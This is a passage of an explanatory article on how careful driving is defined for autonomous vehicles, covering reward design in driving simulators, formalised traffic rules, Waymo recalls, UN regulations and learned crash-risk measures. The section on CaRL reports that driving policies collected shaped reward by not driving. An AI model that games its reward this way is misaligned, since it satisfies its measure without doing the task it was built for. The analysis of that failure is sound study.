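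Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With batches of 16,384 and 300 million recorded moments, the policy trained with the simple reward scored 64. Not all of the rise from 38 to 64 came from scale, because the final policy also had a wider view of the road, among other changes. With those changes but only 10 million moments, it scored 31. Roach in its original form scored 22 and hit other vehicles nearly seven times as often as the final *CaRL* policy, but it had trained on a thirtieth of the data, so the comparison reflects the whole *CaRL* method and doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

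A hand-written planner still scored higher, at 73, but it had an unfair advantage because it had advance information about which dangerous situation would come next.

*CaRL* also used nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Each nuPlan trip lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier, and after finishing, it had no more points to lose. The policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers therefore added points to the simple reward for every moment without a serious failure. These make up 60 of the 100 available points, so a car that stood still for the full 15 seconds would earn 60.

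A further test replaced the multiplying factors for time to collision, comfort and speed with added points, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. It also used twice as much training data. The nuPlan score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 with replayed traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 with traffic that reacts to the car. The collision part of the score barely changed, so the gain came mostly from better progress and comfort.

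The same added reward terms can help in one simulator and do harm in another. In early trials in CARLA, they made the driving worse because the policy could collect the extra reward by not driving. Standing still is harder to learn in nuPlan, where the car starts each trip at the recorded human driver's speed and replayed vehicles may run into it if it stops.

### Whether the results conflict

The two 2025 experiments tested different kinds of reward term, although they seem to support opposite advice. The terms that failed in *CaRL* were Roach's points for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which a car can collect without moving. The risk penalty from Abouelazm and colleagues only subtracts points. Their reward function also subtracts 0.125 points per step from a stationary car for being below the desired speed.

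The learning algorithms also differed. Abouelazm and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action partly from its own estimate for the next moment. A crash can take a long time to affect the estimates for earlier moments, so a penalty that arrives before the crash is especially useful. *CaRL* used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adds up rewards over many steps, and acknowledges that Q-learning might struggle with its simple reward. Kamran and colleagues, who also found that a risk score helped, used Q-learning too.

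*CaRL* also tested its policy in faster traffic, on routes of 1 to 2 km with 5 to 21 scripted dangerous situations each and other vehicles driving at up to 80 km/h. Abouelazm and colleagues tested single junctions at a quarter of that speed. *CaRL* gave its policy the true positions of everything nearby, while theirs had to interpret camera and lidar data.

Both sets of results fit the idea that extra rewards make up for a lack of experience. Roach's shaped reward beat the simple one 34 to 21 with small batches and did worse only with larger ones. But this explanation rests on a few experiments that differ in many ways. A direct test would train both reward functions with the same learner, data and traffic, and run *CaRL* with and without its TTC factor.

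Auxiliary reward terms can still work in larger training runs. According to *CaRL*, another system, GIGAFLOW, keeps many reward terms but varies their weights at random during training, and its designers choose the weights afterwards. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in nuPlan simulations where other traffic reacts, slightly more than the best *CaRL* policy, but it needed about 1,000 times as much simulated experience.

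Researchers have not settled on either approach. In a survey of motion planning, Li and colleagues place *CaRL* in a trend towards simpler rewards and larger training runs. But they find that rewards for lane changes and overtaking typically include collision penalties, distance, time to collision and similar measures. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) still adds up separate reward terms.

Training on more driving also won't make crashes common enough to learn from once a policy drives well. *CaRL* uses 300 million moments at ten per second, which is about 8,300 hours of driving, or roughly 137,000 km at the final policy's average speed of 16.4 km/h. Knox and colleagues' estimate implies that a sober American teenager would have about two crashes over that distance. *CaRL* gets far more because its training routes have a staged danger roughly every 100 metres, such as a car running a red light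 or a parked car's door opening. A policy can learn from these without a separate risk penalty, but only about dangers that somebody has thought to script.

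## Traffic law and the careful-driver standard

Traffic law is a written code of conduct for human drivers, but it leaves them to judge when a left turn is safe. California's Vehicle Code requires a driver turning left to yield to any oncoming vehicle "close enough to constitute a hazard", and to keep yielding until the turn is possible "with reasonable safety". It gives no distance, speed or time, and it doesn't specify whether the turning driver should expect an oncoming car 60 metres away to slow down. The planner has to decide that before it turns, without the hindsight a court has after a crash.

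### Writing down the school-bus rule

Other rules look exact enough to program. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, and to wait until the lights go off. Let B stand for "a school bus ahead has its red lights flashing" and P for "the car is moving past the bus". In temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time, the core of the rule is:

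G (B → ¬P)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". So at every moment, if the lights are flashing, the car must not be moving past the bus.

No car could always obey this. If the lights come on when the car is 2 metres from the bus and travelling at 30 mph, it will pass the bus whatever it does. The rule needs a further condition, C, that the car had room to stop when the lights came on:

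G ((B and C) → ¬P), where C means d ≥ vρ + v²/2b

Here d is the car's distance from the bus at that moment, v is its speed, ρ is its response time and b is how hard it should brake. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with a response time of half a second, the car needs 29 metres to stop if b is 4 metres per second squared, and 18 metres if b is 8. If the car is 25 metres away, it may drive past the children when b is 4 but must brake hard when b is 8. The law doesn't specify b, and relies on drivers to brake as hard as a sensible person would with children about to cross and perhaps a motorcycle close behind.

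B isn't simple either. Many states exempt drivers on the far side of a divided road from stopping for a school bus, but they differ over which roads count as divided. A bus may also have broken down with its lights stuck on, or a police officer may be waving traffic past it. A programmer can add each exception as it comes to mind, but human drivers don't need the list, because police and courts expect them to make sensible exceptions. A driver stuck behind a broken-down bus will eventually get out and ask what is happening, while a car that followed the formula exactly would keep waiting until someone intervened.

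### Two rules in conflict

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rule because another sensible rule conflicted with it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes features that keep the cars from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a Waymo was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

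These features had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour. It began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes wrongly classified the cars as impeding a bus. An inspector who compared the software before and after the release might have found both rules unchanged. The cars' compliance with the law had come to depend on predictions of other road users' intentions, which the law doesn't mention.

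Waymo corrected the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. All 3,067 affected cars had the new software by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. NHTSA had begun an inquiry by then. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that a media report about a single car prompted the inquiry.

Correcting the ranking didn't end the violations. In November 2026 the agency opened a further inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, so the conflict between the two rules was probably not the only cause.

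### Closed freeway lanes

A wrong ranking of priorities may also have helped to send Waymos into roadworks. On 18 May 2026, seven drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In April, six had driven past closure signs on ramps in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the Bay Area incidents: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Both may have contributed.

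A weighted sum can easily produce the second error. Suppose a planner subtracts 5 points for crossing a line of cones and 1,000 for a collision. If staying in the open lane carries a 0.6% risk of a collision with a merging lorry, the expected loss is 6 points, so the car goes through the cones. The closed lane probably looks safer by other measures too. It has little traffic, so time to collision is infinite and there is no car for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to keep a distance from. But the cones mean that people may be working further along the road, where the sensors can't yet detect them.

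Waymo's update gave construction zones more priority over other hazards and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the documents for recall 26E086000, reports that Waymos were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and at the end of November Waymo still had no lasting remedy. It had suspended freeway rides in every city, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) notes that it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

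### Orders from people on the scene

Some rules are made on the spot by people on the road. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers clearing debris from Interstate 280 in San Francisco used a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic and hold it behind them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a driverless Waymo came up to the stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo went back to its place in the queue. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

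The police had emptied the road beyond the patrol cars, and measures of time or distance score an empty road as safest. A planner could pass every such check and still drive towards people picking up debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break as a newcomer to California, not knowing what it was, and slowing down anyway because a police car was swerving across the lanes with its lights on. Hogan concludes that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

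An officer's order can also remain in force when the officer is out of sight. Recall 26E087000 followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, and crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo sent out new software between mid-September and 6 November.

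The program could prevent this by setting a variable H, for "held", to true when an officer signals stop and keeping it true until an officer signals go. The car would then stay stopped even if it lost sight of the officer. But if the officer got into a patrol car and left, H would stay true and the Waymo would never move. A time limit of 30 seconds would release the car too early at a busy junction and keep it waiting needlessly at an abandoned one. A human driver would notice that the officer was walking away, or that the traffic lights were working again and other drivers were obeying them. Hogan also points out that the person waving cars through a red light may not be a police officer.

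Draft guidance for new United Nations rules on automated driving requires strategies for handling officers' orders. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a British proposal that gives examples such as orders to pull over, give way, avoid a particular road and not overtake. Manufacturers could meet the requirement by using remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car. In the I-280 incident, the police had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards, so remote staff could have helped only if they or the car had noticed the problem.

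### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after their adoption, but the formal procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027. The global technical regulation depends on national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of the text into its own rules, or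 explain in writing why it can't.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the central principle as no unreasonable risk and at least the standard of a competent and careful human driver. European Union law, published on EUR-Lex, already requires manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks. The draft that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 also contained some more absolute rules. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", it "shall comply with traffic rules", and after a collision the car must stay where it is unless a road-safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. That last rule would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman underneath it, but it would also have kept the Waymo in Scottsdale stopped on the teenager's foot.

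Carmakers object to both kinds of wording. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American industry, supported adoption but argued that the careful-driver standard sets no baseline and gives no way to show that a system meets it. It also argued that the commands are too absolute, because a ban on causing collisions makes no allowance for blocked sensors, stopping distances or other road users' unpredictable behaviour. Traffic rules differ between states and often call for judgement, so a federal standard can't simply adopt them.

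The Alliance would rewrite the absolute provisions in terms of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure than careful driving. It also asks for measurable pass marks in specific scenarios, which would resolve its objection. However, it acknowledges that researchers are still working on a benchmark for human drivers. The vagueness matters more in the United States than in countries that will use Regulation No. 185. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the law requires objective standards that they can check themselves. Under the UN regulation, an approval authority examines the vehicle first and can interpret the wording.

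Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation No. 185 adds that a vehicle must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. The British guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs permits driving, such as waiting to turn left, that "may technically require" other people to adapt. But a wait that is normal for one minute may be a blockage after twenty, and whoever assesses the car has to decide when it becomes "unreasonable".

Guidance on the careful driver is just as open. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the idea, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They might compare the system with a reference driver, a model of an attentive, competent human, or describe how they expect such a person to behave. *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also summarises a fuller version, which calls the careful driver a "general concept" and does not presume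 that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer's careful driver could therefore take the gap at the left turn while another's waited, and an authority might accept both explanations.

### Numbers for a careful driver

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, defines the careful driver numerically. It requires the system to avoid any foreseeable collision that such a driver could prevent, and it includes a model for identifying those collisions. The model covers three events on motorways and similar roads: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle.

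When another car cuts in, the model driver goes through these steps:

1. The driver perceives a possible risk once the other car is 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane.
2. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
3. Starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second slower. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver begins to brake, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and by 3.9 metres after that, for a total of about 21 metres. If the other car is 22 metres ahead when it reaches the 37.5-centimetre mark, a careful driver would avoid the crash, so the automated system must too. If it is 20 metres ahead, the crash is unavoidable under the model. A driver who needed half a second longer to react would need 26 metres.

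Anyone can recompute this result and get the same answer, whereas IEEE 2846 does not set values for its bounds. But the model driver is careful only in a narrow sense, because it treats the other car as a possible cut-in only after that car has moved 37.5 centimetres sideways. A human who saw the car catching up with a slow lorry might expect a lane change and ease off a few seconds earlier. Using sideways movement in place of intention makes the model easy to calculate but leaves out this anticipation.

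Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". It is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, a level of attention no real person can sustain all the time. Its reaction time is measured from when events begin to contradict what the driver expected, and is longer if the evidence builds up slowly. This suits the left turn better than a fixed delay does, because when an oncoming car that seemed to be slowing speeds up again, its driver's intention becomes clear only gradually. In simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona that Waymo published in 2022, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

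### The child in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a Waymo hit a child near a school, shows the uses and limits of judging driving against a reference driver. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have slowed from 17 mph only to about 14 before hitting the child, whereas the car slowed to below 6. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the car began braking about 2 metres sooner than the model driver, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. That short lead makes a large difference for the child, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6.

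The comparison gives the human driver the same speed as the car, 17 mph, at the moment the child appears. The main objection is that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. Braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed over the same distance, however fast the car is going, so the distance that brought the Waymo from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from

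√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

At 15 mph, the limit in a zone that began 12 metres away, the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached the child. The model driver, who reacts more slowly than the Waymo, could have stopped in time from √(17² − 14²), or about 10 mph. A human with those slower reactions could therefore have avoided the collision by approaching at 9 mph.

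California law partly supports the objection. It forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the visibility and traffic, whatever the posted limit. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had been cautious enough, given the school and the children. How the car braked is a separate question. The comparison is good evidence that it reacted quickly, although Waymo built the model and chose the comparison.

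In Waymo's defence, 17 mph is already slow for a city street, and plenty of human drivers would have been going faster or looking elsewhere. Driving at 10 mph instead would add 46 seconds over 500 metres. Few people would mind that delay outside a school in the morning, but if the car slowed to 10 mph beside every parked vehicle that a child might run out from behind, a trip through a residential district would take 70% longer. A reference driver could include a rule for slowing down near schools, but its designer would have to choose the speed, and the careful-driver standard was supposed to supply that judgement.

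### Broad standards and exact ones

The strongest argument for broad wording is that it covers events nobody foresaw. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the traffic break and repeated entries into work zones where people were present. The incidents had caused no collisions, so a limit on crash rates would have given the department no reason to act, and a list of forbidden manoeuvres written in advance might well have left out overtaking a police roadblock. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the UN draft for the related reason that it prefers performance requirements to prescriptive rules.

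Waymo's experience also shows the weakness of such a standard. The company restricted its freeway service in May, changed the software and resumed in June, but it could not have judged from the phrase "imminent hazard" whether the change was enough. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that this means evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department's statement does not specify an acceptable rate of mistakes. If the department set a limit of one closed-lane entry per million miles, Waymo would have to drive about three million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it had met the limit. Those miles would have to include plenty of roadworks, and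 none of them could be driverless miles on a Californian freeway during the ban.

With an exact standard, an engineer knows the limit before the car drives, but so far such standards cover little of what a car has to do. Regulation No. 157 deals with a car that cuts in on a motorway, but its model does not include an oncoming driver who may or may not yield. Regulators are now trying to add detail. The UN working party produced a guidance document for both new regulations on 13 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until at least July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on work zones, emergency responders and local differences in traffic law.

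## Definitions learned from driving data and crash records

When a regulator asks for careful driving, someone else has to define what a careful driver does. Recordings of everyday traffic are one source for a definition, because they show what gaps people leave and how hard they brake at each speed and on each kind of road. An engineer can fit a measure of risk to those recordings instead of specifying a safe distance by hand. Engineers can then test any definition against crash records, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it.

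### Thresholds that depend on context

In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) argue that no fixed threshold suits every driver and every road. Earlier studies found that the gaps drivers leave vary with speed, visibility and road type. Moving the cut-off for harsh braking also changes which drivers look worst.

Their own system adjusts its thresholds over time and between drivers. They tested it on about 2,450 hours of driving by 39 people in Belgium. Labels based on headway, weighted by speed, were more stable than labels based on harsh braking and acceleration. The system also adjusts a threshold when its models get worse at predicting the resulting labels. This helps keep the labels predictable, but predictable labels don't necessarily identify the driving that leads to crashes.

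*PRISMA* (2023) uses recorded traffic to calculate the probability that the present situation will soon lead to a crash. Its results adapt to local driving habits, and it needs no separate assumptions about how drivers behave. Its worked example covers only one car following another.

### The gaps that drivers normally keep

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) developed the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. The measure also covers merging and crossing. It learns from ordinary driving and needs no examples of crashes.

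A neural network receives a description of an encounter between two vehicles, including their sizes, their speeds and the direction of one from the other. It then predicts how the gap s varies among drivers in that situation. GSSM assumes that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the situation. The share of drivers who would leave a longer gap is

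F = 1 − Φ((ln s − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that the typical gap on a motorway is 54 metres at 108 km/h, and that σ is 0.4. About 4% of drivers leave less than 27 metres, and about one in 80,000 leaves less than 10.

F is close to 100% for every very short gap, so it hardly separates the worst cases. GSSM therefore uses extreme-value statistics, which deal with the largest or smallest of many observations. The chance that n independent drivers all leave more than s is Fⁿ. This chance falls to a half when

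n = ln 0.5 / ln F

An observer would therefore have to watch n drivers to have an even chance of seeing a gap as short as s. In the example, n is about 16 for the 27-metre gap and 56,000 for the 10-metre gap. The typical gap is much shorter in slow, dense traffic, so a 10-metre gap would look normal there.

Jiao and colleagues found that GSSM was more accurate than existing measures, and gave earlier warnings, in rear-end, merging and crossing encounters. Adding data and context improved it further. The direction of the gap, the condition of the road surface and the vehicles' movements over the previous second most influenced rises in risk.

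GSSM still needs a threshold for n. A car that brakes whenever n passes 1,000 will brake much more often than one that brakes only when n passes 100,000, and recordings of normal driving can't show which threshold is right.

### When normal driving is risky

A gap can be common and still be dangerous. A distribution of the kind GSSM uses, fitted to the left-lane gaps in the German insurers' drone recordings, has a typical gap of 1.6 seconds. Under that distribution, about one driver in 35 would follow at 10 metres or less at 108 km/h, compared with one in 80,000 in the earlier example. In both cases, a driver 10 metres behind has only a third of a second to react if the car in front brakes hard.

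Treating rare situations as risky can also lead to the opposite error, where a harmless situation is classed as dangerous. A car that squeezes past a delivery van at walking pace may leave an unusually small gap with little chance of hurting anyone. Li and colleagues argue in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that rare situations aren't always dangerous and that common ones can be.

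Training only on careful drivers would reduce the first error, but somebody would have to decide which drivers are careful. Choosing drivers who have never crashed wouldn't be enough, because many tailgaters haven't crashed either.

### Learning from pairs of situations

Crashes and near-crashes show more directly which situations lead to harm. But they are rare, and nobody can say exactly how probable a crash was at each moment before it happened. Li and colleagues therefore train a network on pairs of situations, labelled to show which of the two is more dangerous.

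The network gives every situation a score R. The probability that situation a is more dangerous than situation b is then

P(a > b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

If a scores 2 points more than b, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelled orderings as probable as possible. The pairs come from three sources:

- two moments from the same crash or near-crash, with the later one labelled as more dangerous
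- a moment from a crash or near-crash and a moment from normal driving
- a recorded moment and an altered copy that should be more dangerous, for example because the gap is shorter

Li and colleagues took 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study. They tested the network on 100-Car events left out of training and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger study not used in training. In the table, warning time is the longest average warning a measure gave when at least 90% of its warnings were correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe sequences that set off a warning, averaged over settings that caught at least 90% of the dangerous ones.

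| Measure | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 | False-alarm rate, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 3.3 s | 1.8 s | 48.0% |
| GSSM | 3.5 s | 2.6 s | 23.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 4.3 s | 6.0 s | 14.2% |

The network gave much longer warnings than GSSM, but its warnings were no more reliable on SHRP2. At settings that caught at least 90% of the crashes, up to about 94% of each method's warnings were correct.

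That reliability depends on how many of the test sequences are dangerous, and very few sequences on the road are. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 14% of the others. Only about one warning in 150 would then be correct. The safe sequences from the 100-Car study were also unusually calm, because Li and colleagues left out any with braking above 1.5 metres per second squared. That limit would exclude the ordinary stop behind a queue described earlier, which involved braking at 1.8.

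The labels also rely on hindsight. If an oncoming driver speeds up and hits a turning car, every moment leading up to the crash counts as more dangerous than normal driving, even when nobody could yet tell that the driver would not yield. The error shrinks with enough data, because the same situation also appears in turns that ended safely, so its score ends up between those of safe and dangerous driving. That correction may be weak with only 180 dangerous sequences. The labelling also encourages a high score from the start of every crash recording, which may explain some of the longer warnings.

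The network learned much more from real events than from physical reasoning or simulation. Li and colleagues compared the sources on a scale where 1 means no false alarms at high detection rates. Training only on pairs of moments from the same event reached 0.91, while training on altered copies levelled off at about 0.61. Training only on simulated events reached about 0.20, though these events helped when real data were scarce.

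A much simpler model performed nearly as well as the network on the 100-Car events. It combined GSSM with two older measures, the braking needed to avoid a conflict and the time margin between two vehicles at a crossing point, and learned only how to scale and weight them. Its false-alarm rate was 3.5%, compared with 2.9% for the network and 17.2% for GSSM alone. However, its warnings came 0.7 seconds later than the network's. An engineer can also see how much each measure contributes to the simpler model's result.

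### A formula that data can adjust

FutureRisk, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, limits how far learning can depart from a physical formula. It starts with the time a driver needs to deal with a hazard:

τ = t + v/a + ε

Here t is the reaction time, v is the closing speed, a is the available braking and ε is an allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.2 seconds, the typical required time τ is 3.2 seconds. A network can then adjust τ by at most a factor of two, to between 1.6 and 6.4 seconds.

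A second part of the network estimates when a collision or a hard evasive manoeuvre is likely. The risk score is roughly the probability that either happens within the required time. A final learned correction can multiply or divide the odds by up to 7.4, so a score of 10% could rise as high as 45% or fall as low as 1.5%. The factor of two therefore limits the required time but not the final score. Luo and colleagues calculate that about 70% of the score is anchored to the physical formula, but that 70% includes the learned time adjustment and the learned event estimates.

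On DeepAccident, a collection of simulated drives, FutureRisk gave a drive that ended in a collision a higher score than one that didn't 79% of the time. The best version of time to collision did so 69% of the time, GSSM 57% and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison with GSSM was uneven because FutureRisk had trained on other DeepAccident drives, while GSSM had trained only on real traffic. On Bench2Drive, a second simulated collection that neither had trained on, FutureRisk scored 83% and GSSM 82%. Even that small lead may be partly due to the collision labels, which came from the same geometric test that Luo and colleagues used to build FutureRisk's training target.

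People still make several of the choices in FutureRisk. The score is trained to match a target that compares the actual time to collision with τ, which depends on a reaction time and a braking rate that the designers set. If the vehicles never touch, the target is zero, however close they came. Luo and colleagues therefore add a second label for near misses, which marks an event as critical when braking or swerving passes the 95th percentile for that type of encounter in that collection. This means about one moment in 20 passes the cut-off, whether the traffic is calm or dangerous.

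Using the 90th or 99th percentile instead made little difference to how well the score identified collisions. Removing the near-miss label improved collision identification from 79% to 82%. But the score then barely distinguished gentle from severe evasive action in collision-free drives, and its correlation with the severity of that action fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Like counts of harsh braking, the label doesn't separate justified hard stops from careless ones.

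FutureRisk can't be used to rule out a turn beforehand, because calculating it requires data on what the other road users did next. It can be used to score a finished test drive, but scores are comparable only between drives with the same vehicles nearby, because the score rises with the number of vehicles. For example, ten vehicles that each add a risk of 5% give a total of about 40%.

### Rewards learned from people

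Even with a better risk score, a designer still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this trade-off from human driving by searching for a reward function under which the recorded choices would score well.

Suppose drivers at a junction will wait 20 seconds to avoid a crash risk of more than one in a million, but will turn if the risk is lower. Their choices imply that a crash is as bad as 20 million seconds of delay. If a reward function subtracts 0.1 points per second of waiting, the matching collision penalty is 2 million points. Many published reward functions described earlier subtract 500 or less for a collision.

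The calculation assumes that drivers judge the risk correctly. If the real risk is one in 100,000 and drivers mistake it for one in a million, an analyst who uses the real risk will infer a penalty of only 200,000 points. A policy trained on that penalty would reflect the drivers' misjudgement as if it were a preference for speed.

In another method, people choose the better of two trajectories. A network then learns a reward from their answers, often with the same formula that Li and colleagues use for ranked pairs. People can object to things that crash records leave out, such as driving that frightens a pedestrian. But two turns with crash risks of one in a thousand and one in a million can look the same on video. A person who has seen how a clip ends may also judge the decision by its outcome, so it would be better to stop the clip when the driver decides.

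In the 2026 ranked-pair results, the network learned much less from pairs that differed only in a physical detail, such as a shorter gap, than from real events. Answers from people who always prefer the longer gap or the slower car would provide similar information, so they might add little to a distance rule.

### How many miles a test needs

Engineers can test any definition by checking whether vehicles that follow it crash less. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, argued that this would take too much driving. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. They expected society to demand that machines be 1,000 times safer, which would mean one fatal accident per 30 billion miles.

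A car would have to drive about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than one per 30 billion miles. Driving 30 billion miles without one would not be enough, because a car that averages exactly that rate has a 37% chance of doing so.

They also argued that any change to the planning software would mean starting again, because the change might introduce a new fault. Miles on empty roads would prove little about driving in traffic. Counting near-accidents would provide more data, but they doubted these would predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases. Simulation would not solve the problem either, because a new policy might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't model. They concluded that safety needed a formal model such as RSS.

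### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 182 instead of 1,023, regardless of fault. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

These results don't contradict the 2017 argument, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. *Simulating the Unseen* by Li and colleagues gives a rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles across the United States in 2023, so injury crashes are about 300 times as frequent. At that national rate, we would expect about 3.4 deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would be only modest evidence of an improvement. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841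 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At its recent rate of about 50 million miles every three months, Waymo would take about 150 years to reach 30 billion miles.

Software changes have affected the average less than the argument suggests. At the end of 2025, Waymo also reported an 82% reduction over about 171 million miles, so the next 100 million miles, on later software, must have gone about equally well. But an average can stay the same while one manoeuvre gets worse. For example, the school-bus violations of 2025 began with a single software release and had caused no known collisions when Waymo recalled the software.

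The human benchmark involves choices too. Waymo takes it from police reports, leaves out freeways, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%, so the main result doesn't depend on it. Differences between cities depend more on the benchmark. Waymo's own rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times as high.

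The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

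Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. They don't show that the cars match a careful driver, the standard regulators ask for. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average includes distracted drivers and older cars, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Better braking would still prevent injuries, but it would not show that the car makes good decisions before it has to brake.

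### What a total leaves out

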